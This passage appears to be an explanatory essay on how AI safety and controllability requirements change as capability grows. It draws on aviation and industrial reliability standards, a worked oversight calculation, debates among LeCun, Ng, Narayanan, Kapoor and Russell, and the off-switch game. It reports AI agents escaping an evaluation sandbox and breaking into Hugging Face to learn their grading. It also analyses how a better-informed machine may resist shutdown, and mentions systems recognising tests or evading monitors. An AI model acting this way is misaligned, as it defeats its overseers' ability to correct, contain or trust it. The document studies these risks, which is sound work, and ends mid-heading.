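# How AI safety and controllability requirements change as capabilities increase

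## What it means for safety requirements to depend on capability

In AI safety, controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct, restrict and stop an AI system, including when the system has made an error. Few people in the field object to it, but they disagree about when it must become a condition of building and using a system, and whether developers may treat it as secondary while their systems are still weak. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether stronger systems misbehave more often. Much of it, though, comes from people using "capable" to mean either what a system can do or what someone has let it do.

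A small plumbing firm that uses an AI assistant for its paperwork can illustrate the difference between capability, authority and controllability. The assistant's capability is what it can do when somebody uses it well, such as turning a scribbled job sheet into a correct invoice. Its authority is what it has the permission and access to do without a person approving each action. An assistant that drafts invoices for the owner to send has very little authority. Giving it the firm's bank login greatly increases its authority but doesn't change its capability. The system is controllable if the owner, on noticing a wrong payment at noon, can stop the assistant and reverse what it did that morning.

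Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and what its developers and users intend. If told to bring down the overdue accounts, an aligned assistant writes to the customers who owe money, while a misaligned one might mark the debts as paid. Misuse is a different problem because the fault lies with a person, such as a fraudster who asks the assistant for convincing fake invoices and gets them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that is acting against their intentions. In the plumbing firm, the owner would cancel the assistant's access and money would keep leaving the account. Her bank could still freeze the account, so this is a mild example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would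 be extremely costly or impossible.

### Capability and authority

Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They divide opportunity into criticality (how important the systems it touches are, such as a power grid), access (the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection) and permissions (what it may do there, such as run code or move money). These three factors are properties of the deployment, not the model. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

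A system can have high capability and little authority, or the reverse. A highly capable model that answers questions for one careful reader has almost no authority, while a valve controller in a chemical plant has almost no capability but can still burst a pressure vessel. People who say that weak systems hardly need to be controllable tend to picture a weak system with little authority, while their opponents often have the valve controller in mind, so both can be right about their own example.

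In practice, more capable AI systems tend to get more authority, because people hand work over to whatever does it well. Bengio and colleagues point to economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage. They add that companies may feel pressure to drop safeguards, such as tight permissions, when these take time or money. But people decide how much authority to give AI systems, and they could decide otherwise.

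Capability also matters when a system's authority stays the same. A model that knows more is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, even if it can only answer questions. And some of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control, such as recognising tests or evading monitors, would weaken the restrictions that limit a system's authority. So limiting authority is a real alternative to limiting capability, but it becomes less dependable as the system gets better at evading those limits.

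### Requirements that follow the hazard

Engineers in older industries decide how safe a machine has to be based on what harm it could do and how often people would tolerate that harm, not on how clever the machine is. Risk, in this sense, combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

One general standard of this kind is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers safety systems that rely on electronics or software, from emergency shutdown in process plants to railway signalling. Under this standard, a hazard analysis determines what a safety function has to do, and a risk assessment determines how reliably it has to do it (IEC, 2022). In the IEC's example, a valve on a pressure vessel should open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and this function should reduce the risk of a rupture by a factor of 150.

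There are four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives the permitted rates of dangerous failure for a safety function that runs continuously or has to act more than about once a year. A dangerous failure is one that could leave the equipment in a hazardous state or the function unable to act. The last column converts these rates into years of continuous operation.

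| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For safety functions that are needed less often, engineers count failures per demand instead. A SIL 1 function may fail up to one time in ten, and a SIL 4 function less than one time in 10,000. The level applies to the safety function, not the machine. A sophisticated factory press and a crude one need the same level of protection if they would crush hands equally often when unguarded.

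Aviation works the same way, with stricter limits for the worst failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, classifies failures by their effect and sets a maximum probability per flight hour for each class. Minor failures, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur at up to about one in 1,000. The limit is about one in 100,000 for major failures, one in 10 million for hazardous ones, and one in a billion for catastrophic ones, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each step up in severity tightens the limit a hundredfold. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion limit came from the aim of having fewer than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause an accident, so each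 gets a hundredth of the allowance.

The binding rule requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. The figure of one in a billion is an FAA guideline outside the rule, and the FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show compliance, because the inputs are too uncertain. The ban on single failures matters here because it applies even when an engineer can argue that the component hardly ever breaks, with narrow exceptions for conditions that are themselves extremely remote or physically implausible.

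Seat-back entertainment shows the difference between a requirement and an extra. The FAA sets no reliability figure for the screens, because a dead screen hurts nobody. But the manufacturer must still show that the screens, working or broken, will not start a fire, expose passengers to high voltage or interfere with essential systems. Fire safety is a requirement, unlike picture quality, because the aircraft will not be certified without it. Someone has set the condition in advance, the manufacturer must provide evidence of meeting it, and someone else can withhold approval.

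The same test works for AI. Checking a model for dangerous knowledge is a useful improvement, but it is not a requirement if the developer would release the model whatever the result. A developer does face a requirement if it must first present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) and would hold the release if the argument failed. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most AI risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. The decision to hold a release was therefore usually made by someone who worked for the company that wanted it.

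### A worked example

A safety requirement can change greatly even when the model stays the same. For example, suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers a day and 0.1% of them, or one a day, are harmful. If a person reviews every answer and catches 99% of the harmful ones, then on average one gets past the reviewer every hundred days.

Now suppose the same model gets more authority. It runs as a fleet of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and act with little human involvement. Together they take 1,000,000 actions a day. The error rate is still 0.1%, so 1,000 of those actions are harmful. Reviewers can't read them all, so they read a random 1%, just as carefully as before. That sample contains about ten harmful actions, of which the reviewers catch 9.9 on average, leaving about 990 undetected each day.

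In general,

harmful acts that slip through per day = N × p × (1 − r × c),

where N is the number of acts a day, p the share that are harmful, r the share that people review and c the share of harmful acts that a reviewer catches. To return to 0.01 a day with the same thin review, p has to fall to 0.01 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.9901), which is almost exactly one in 100 million. The model has to become about 99,000 times more reliable. A factor of 1,000 comes from the volume of work and a factor of 99 from the loss of review. Nothing comes from the model having become worse, or from any bad intention on its part.

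At ten seconds an action, reading all million actions would take about 2,800 hours a day, or some 350 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would still miss ten harmful actions. Choosing which actions to read takes far less labor. If an automatic monitor could pick out a 1% that contained 90% of the harmful actions, the firm's existing reviewers could cut the number missed each day from 990 to about 109. The firm would still be some 11,000 times worse off than with the original assistant.

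The 99% catch rate is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers stay alert, and there is evidence that they don't. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

A deeper problem is that the calculation uses averages. Rausand distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, which have a definite cause, such as a software error, and can be removed only by changing the design or the procedure. A flaw in a model seems more like a systematic failure. Every copy shares it, so the year's harmful actions may all happen in one afternoon. It would also be hard for a developer to prove that it had reached the target. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100 million, testers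 would need about 300 million trial actions with no harmful ones, which is 300 days of work for the whole fleet.

These calculations treat every harmful act as equally bad. Suppose instead that a bad answer takes an hour to put right, while a bad action, such as deleting a customer database, takes 100 hours. The error rate now has to fall to about one in 10 billion to keep the expected damage where it was. Severity matters in aviation too. The original assistant's rate of 0.01 a day is about four in 10,000 per hour. On the FAA's scale, that would be acceptable for a minor failure, some 40 times too frequent for a major one and about 400,000 times too frequent for a catastrophe. Chatbots aren't certified by flight-hour rules, but the comparison shows how the same residual rate can be fine or intolerable depending on what the errors do.

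Greater capability changes nearly every term in this sum. Companies give better systems more work, which raises N. It also lowers r unless they hire enough reviewers to keep up. Reviewers may find expert-level work harder to judge, which lowers c, and the worst thing the system could do gets worse. But better systems may also make fewer mistakes, which lowers p. The safety requirement depends on whether p falls fast enough to offset the other changes, which is an empirical question.

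### Present capability and the four positions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts this length at about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from The Information. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had already recorded gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and the use of AI tools in real cyberattacks by state-associated groups and others.

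These results are weighted towards work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that systems manage much shorter tasks in real, messy work than the benchmarks suggest. If he is right, companies have less reason to hand long projects to AI for now. His argument applies less to fleets of agents that take many short actions, which is where the 990 a day came from.

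People disagree about how developers should match safety requirements to capability. Some think controllability can wait until systems are strong enough for their failures to matter. Others want safety in the design from the start, because it is hard to add later and because even simple automation has caused accidents. A third group would require stricter safeguards each time a model reaches a capability threshold that its developer has stated in advance. Still others doubt the evidence that this approach would rely on, because a safety method's success on a weak system may be little evidence that it will work on a strong one.

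## The case for leaving controllability until systems are strong

There are five independent arguments for waiting: a weak system is limited in what it can do, there is no finished design to make safe yet, people catch a weak system's errors, early safety work takes resources, and reliability may improve by itself. Each argument depends on conditions that only some systems meet.

### What a weak system cannot do

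Some AI systems could not cause a catastrophe even if someone built them to try. Safety researchers call the reasoning behind this an argument from inability. They identify a skill that a particular disaster would require, and an easier task that any system with that skill could do. If a system fails at the easier task however hard people try to make it succeed, they conclude that it cannot cause the disaster.

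An AI system can't cause a harm that is beyond its abilities, whatever its aims. A model that muddles a routine laboratory procedure can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, even if no one has trained it to refuse. Unlike most other assurances about AI, this one doesn't rely on the system continuing to behave as it did in testing.

The argument from inability relies on the easier task being necessary and on the testers having measured the system's full ability. The harm also has to come from the system's skill, not from where somebody installed it, as with the valve controller. And the system has to stay weak, which its developer can't promise once outsiders have a copy they can train further or connect to better tools. Even when the argument is sound, it covers only the disasters it names, so a model that could never kill thousands of people might still be able to empty a firm's bank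 account.

### Cheap tests in place of full safeguards

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* turns this reasoning into a draft policy for developers whose models trail the leaders. Such a developer may treat a model as safe to build and release, with respect to catastrophic risks, if it scores below set thresholds on both general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming and inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The developer must also not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data.

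If any condition fails, stricter rules apply, and the developer has to test for hazardous abilities directly, for example by having people without expertise attempt safe stand-ins for weapons work with and without the model's help. It also has to protect the model against theft and get outside approval before training its leading models further. If it can't confirm that its security is adequate within four weeks of starting the tests, it has to halt frontier development. A multiple-choice test is much cheaper, so a small developer saves a lot.

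METR concedes that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous skills, and recommends setting thresholds well below the scores of human experts and existing models. But it leaves the developer to fill in the numbers. The reference scores suggest that a comfortable margin can shrink quickly. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20%, and its o1, from the same year, scored 33%.

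Unlike simply waiting, the template specifies when the waiting ends. Developers forecast how much more computing power would take a model past the marks, and report to an outside auditor every three to six months. The suggested marks are also defined relative to the frontier of early 2024, not the current one, so a company one year behind the leaders in 2026 would be well past the marks. That seems right, since a dangerous skill is still dangerous when a competitor's model has more of it.

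### Making a turbojet safe in 1930

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people are trying to make something safe before anyone has invented it. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he called the debate premature until there is a "semi credible design" for human-level AI.

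Waiting until systems are strong makes good engineering sense. Nobody can predict when a turbine blade will fail without knowing its alloy, its speed and the temperature of the gas around it. A safety rule written for the wrong design may protect nobody and get in the way of the right design.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, which might become a problem in hundreds of years. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng noted that translation software had read more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people did. He repeated the Mars comparison in writing in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding that nobody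 had landed on Mars yet.

That evidence was soon out of date. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are not alarmists, observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that language models had made it relatively trivial to build a translation application. This suggests that a weakness in current systems is a poor guide to how many decades remain, though it doesn't refute Ng on catastrophe.

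How long it is safe to wait depends on the rate of progress. Suppose a system would need to be 100 times more capable, on some scale, before its failures became dangerous. That would take about 13 years if capability doubled every two years, but about two years if it doubled every 3.6 months, the recent rate on METR's measure of task length. Task length isn't a measure of danger, so these figures only illustrate how much the Mars argument depends on the speed of progress.

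Another weakness of the turbojet comparison is that engineers learned from crashes. When TIME published LeCun's account of how aviation became safe, the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error. LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people too, but says they won't wipe out humanity, which his critics dispute. Learning from a crash requires surviving engineers, wreckage to study and time to ground the other aircraft. The comparison also relies on a technology that engineers succeeded in making safe, and the history of hydrogen airships would support a more pessimistic conclusion.

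It is also hard to say when a design exists. Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January 1930, so even LeCun's example had a design on paper. Under this argument, safety work should start as soon as a credible design exists. LeCun can wait because he doesn't think language models are that design. In Seoul in October 2026, he called for an entirely new kind of AI that predicts what will happen next in the physical world, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). For anyone who thinks today's agents are early versions of dangerous systems, the same comparison is a reason to start safety work now.

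LeCun's fallback is that if you realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it". That requires a warning and a company that heeds it. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a record of LeCun's exchange with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people will get and how reliably firms like Meta would stop. The commenter also distinguished "we will see the threat and stop" from "there is no threat". The first claim implies that someone should be measuring the danger and have the power to slow development.

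### Errors that a person would notice

When an assistant is weak, its user is often a sufficient safeguard. The user reads everything it writes, and most of its mistakes are obvious, so it can make many of them without doing much harm. A bad poem wastes only a minute of the reader's time, so it would not be worth a developer's time to spend a year making the poems more reliable.

Users can catch a weak system's mistakes only if they can recognise the right answer. New York City offered a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. The chatbot was weak and had no authority, but its users were still badly placed to spot wrong answers because people ask such a system about regulations they don't know.

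Professionals can be in the same position. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Doctors can dismiss a false alarm, but they get no alert to review when the tool misses a case.

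A developer also can't preserve this protection just by keeping a person involved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if someone must approve every action, either that person will approve actions without properly checking them, or a less safe competitor that skips the approvals will win the business.

### The price of starting early

Early safety work takes money and staff, and it can make a system less useful. The same request for a persuasive email could serve marketing or fraud. If the developer trains the model to refuse it, honest users lose a tool, while a fraudster can split the job into innocent-looking requests. Training a model to be useless at finding software flaws also prevents people from using it to find and fix them.

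Money spent on early safety work may also be wasted, because the next system may work differently. Whether this justifies waiting depends on how much more the work would cost later. Suppose early work costs 1 unit, the same work costs k units later, and q is the chance that the early work still applies to the later design. Starting early then costs 1 + (1 − q) × k on average, and waiting costs k, so starting early is cheaper when q is greater than 1/k. If the work costs five times as much later, starting early is cheaper on average when the early work has more than a one-in-five chance of carrying over. If it costs the same later, starting early never saves money. This calculation leaves out any harm the weak system does in the meantime and assumes there will be time to do the work later.

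OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known case of caution with a weak model. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for a few paragraphs but often became incoherent. In February, OpenAI announced the model but held back the full version, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It published the smallest version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In the accompanying post, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

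People who favour waiting can fairly cite the delayed release of the full-size GPT-2 as nine months of caution with no visible benefit. The delay is unlikely to have prevented misuse, because two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the model by August. More likely, GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be useful for fraud.

Some of the effort did have lasting value, though. Releasing a model in steps, while outside researchers look for misuse, works for any model. OpenAI's detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text, was of little use for later models that wrote differently. So q seems to be higher for procedures than for tools, and a developer with a small budget might reasonably start with the procedures.

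### Reliability that arrives with capability

Customers don't pay for systems that keep making mistakes, so even a developer that only wants to sell its product will make it more dependable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to produce most of this improvement, because poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense. Their evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it.

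In that example, a regulator could take the licence away, and everyone could trace the crashes to a particular car. When people can't trace the harm, the market puts less pressure on companies to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a case in which companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act.

Systems' reliability also has to improve faster than people hand them work. The fleet of agents in the earlier calculation needed an error rate about 99,000 times lower to be as safe as the assistant it replaced. If each new generation halved the error rate, that would take 17 generations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which systems can do a task long before they can do it reliably. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to close this gap, partly because nobody could safely test them on a large scale until they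 were already fairly good. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor say they published a paper with Stephan Rabanser in February 2026 on measuring the gap in AI agents.

Dependability is also not quite the same as controllability. Users still need to be able to stop a dependable agent, and an agent that finishes more of its assignments might be more likely to keep working on one that its user is trying to cancel.

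### Control at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed related argument, although they don't recommend waiting. They want people to put most of the controls outside the model. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades and remained tools that people ran, not that AI is mundane or predictable.

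Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they propose limiting how much power AI systems get as a result. A system gets power over a hospital or a bank when the people in charge grant it, so those people can grant less of it, or grant it slowly. People who worry about superintelligence fear that capability will lead to power, and power to loss of control. They tend to assume that nobody can stop capable systems from becoming powerful, so they focus on aligning them.

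They also think people do grant it slowly. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They favour controls that fall between trusting the model and having a person approve every action. Operators can restrict a system's access to what its job requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when a measurement passes a set limit. Simpler, more dependable AI systems can monitor the capable ones. The defences they favour against fraudulent email are spam filters and secure browsers, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

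Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give an important job to a machine that interprets instructions with disastrous literalness. If a robot stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly, people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of a factory. This argument is persuasive for incompetent systems, but weaker for a system that behaves well in minor jobs because it has recognised them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important but ordinary engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals. If that engineering falls behind, though, a system's good record in minor jobs is no longer evidence of how it will behave in major ones.

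AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes three views it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay: that control without alignment is enough, that a category of "speculative" risks deserves less priority, and that society shouldn't prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. The last criticism fits LeCun and Ng better. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for a world beyond the one they describe, but they ask governments to spend now on what they call resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

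Resilience depends on someone funding it, and Kapoor and Narayanan called the US government's record on it underwhelming in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asked whether AI's risks made it abnormal after all. They also acknowledged that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. They still preferred resilience to restricting models because they thought restrictions would gain a few months at most. But the public benefits little from either approach unless someone uses it to strengthen hospitals and power grids.

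### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. This counts against the theory that risk comes mainly from deployment, because no customer was using the agents.

LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain a system during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In his view, the agents had done what their makers designed them to do, and better security would have prevented the incidents. His main worry, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, is large companies shaping regulation to keep out competitors. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul, he argued that current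 AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, that progress will be gradual, and that developing AI with proper standards is safer than building jets (박).

LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But a sandbox is a controllability measure, so he is in effect saying that developers neglected controllability in systems he considers weak. A decade earlier he had written, half in jest, that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", a remark quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. The July break-in was nothing like a takeover, but by LeCun's account a leading company had made some of those mistakes.

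It is harder to tell whether Ng still holds his position in 2026. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in 2023, compared AI to electricity and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped", but he wrote it before companies ran hundreds of agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how fast it could advance in a field like cybersecurity. These revisions weaken the part of their theory that links risk to deployment more than the part that links it to authority, because a test with a route to the internet gives a system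 authority even if the developer didn't intend it.

They still expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. They think the incidents support their belief in gradual change, since the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But they no longer expect companies to supply control unprompted. In the September essay, they call for legal liability for what agents do and urgent investment in methods of controlling them, on the grounds that known methods would have prevented the July break-in but won't be enough for more capable agents. They write that one test of their own framework is whether public anger over the incidents changes how companies behave.

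## The case for building safety in from the start

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks that developers can't add controllability to many AI designs after building them. Most arguments for waiting assume that they can. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because the phrase takes the AI as given and leaves someone else to tame it. He compared that job to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He wants engineers to make safe AI instead, meaning systems built in a way that gives people reason to trust them before any testing.

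### Why Russell objects to the usual design

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. That works in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Russell argues that outside such artificial settings people can hardly ever write down everything they care about, and that a more capable machine will pursue the incomplete objective more effectively. A machine with the sole objective of preventing climate change might get rid of the people who cause it. Under the standard model, a mistake in the objective therefore does more damage as capability rises, and a developer who waits for strong systems will be correcting it when it is most harmful.

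Language models don't quite fit this description, as Russell acknowledges. They learn by imitating text written by people, who have goals. He expects the models to pick up those goals and pursue them as their own, and he gives the example of chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them. If he is right, the fault arises during basic training, and later corrections only hide it. Adding safety afterwards "just absolutely doesn't work", he said, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

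In the same speech he compared AI with nuclear power. He said European plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies publicly put the risk of human extinction at 10–20%, and engineers had privately told him 60 or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". His figures imply a factor of 1 million to 7 million, and they compare a yearly rate from engineering analysis with guesses about a single event. The more telling difference is that AI developers, unlike nuclear engineers, can't calculate a failure rate.

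Russell and LeCun agree that large language models may be a detour on the way to human-level AI. LeCun sees this as a reason to wait, while Russell thinks the companies have chosen the wrong design. In his talk, Russell imagined an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, then asked the FAA to certify birds that ate the passengers or dropped them in the sea. No amount of testing the birds would give the FAA the kind of evidence an engineer can give for a wing.

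The story makes the regulator's decision look easier than it is, because its listeners know that aeroplanes work. In a world without aeroplanes, a regulator who rejected the birds would be banning flight. Russell accepts that his own alternative isn't ready to replace ChatGPT.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace their progress, Russell replied that slowing down was like approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted developers to demonstrate the necessary safety properties before releasing a system, as with aeroplanes and medicines (interview in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). A former safety lead at OpenAI similarly asked in October for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before frontier releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee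 says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell instead proposes a machine that has to serve people's preferences but starts out uncertain what they are. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine act in the same setting and receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the payoff depends on. The machine has to infer it from what the human does, including commands, corrections and the things the human leaves alone. If the plumbing firm's assistant worked this way, it would treat "bring down the overdue accounts" as evidence about what the owner wants, and would probably ask before writing off a debt.

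For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny settings with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used Minecraft, where an assistant helped a player build one of more than 10^400 possible houses without seeing the plan. A standard learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers did better by training the assistant to predict the player's goal and actions separately from choosing its own actions.

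With a simulated Minecraft player, the new assistant cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This is a modest kind of controllability that nobody had to program. But few human goals are as clear-cut as a Minecraft house, where each block is either right or wrong.

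### The off-switch game

An assistant that takes a hint about a wall might still resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) studies this case. It starts from the premise that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In the game, the machine moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Both players score whatever the action is worth to the human. She knows that value, but the machine has only an estimate.

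Suppose first that the human never makes a mistake, so she allows every good action and stops every bad one. If the machine waits for her decision, it keeps all the good outcomes and gets zero instead of the bad ones, so it never loses by waiting. It gains if there is some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad, even when the machine is 99% sure that the action is good. The machine defers because her decision gives it information it lacks, not because a rule requires it to.

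Real people do make mistakes, and a simplified version of the game shows what follows. Say the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Then

acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

In the second line, the first term covers good actions that she correctly allows, and the second covers bad actions that she lets through. Waiting beats acting when p − e > 2p − 1, which simplifies to 1 − p > e. The machine therefore gains by deferring only when its chance of error is higher than hers. If she is wrong one time in ten, the values are as follows.

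| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the human | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |

In every row, the machine aims to do what is best for the human. Only its information improves, and that is enough to make her off switch an obstacle. So a machine can become less willing to be corrected as it becomes better informed, even if its goals stay the same and its code has no faults. A developer who tested it at 60% confidence would see it defer reliably and might assume it always would.

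Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. For a machine whose estimate follows a bell curve, they found that

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where μ is the machine's average estimate of the action's worth, σ² measures its uncertainty, s is how closely the human's decisions follow the action's true worth, and c is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting, while confidence and an erratic human count against it. Their example of an erratic human is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, whom nobody would give a big red off switch.

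If a bad action cost 1,000 instead of 10 in the simplified game, the machine would do better not to act alone until it was about 99.9% sure. At 95% confidence, waiting would be worth 3.55 and acting would lose 40.5 on average. When errors are disastrous, the machine therefore has reason to keep the off switch until it is much more confident, as long as its estimate of the disaster is right.

Consulting people also takes up their time. If each consultation reduced the payoff by 1 unit, the break-even confidence would fall from 90% to 80%. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the original result depends on human feedback having no such downside. Giving feedback to a fleet of agents taking a million actions a day would require a great deal of human time.

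An obvious remedy is to make the machine less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this preserves the off switch but makes the machine less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They inferred that preserving the incentive to accept oversight will probably get harder as AI systems make more complex decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also describes the tension between preserving the off switch and keeping the machine useful.

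### Whether a well-informed machine should obey

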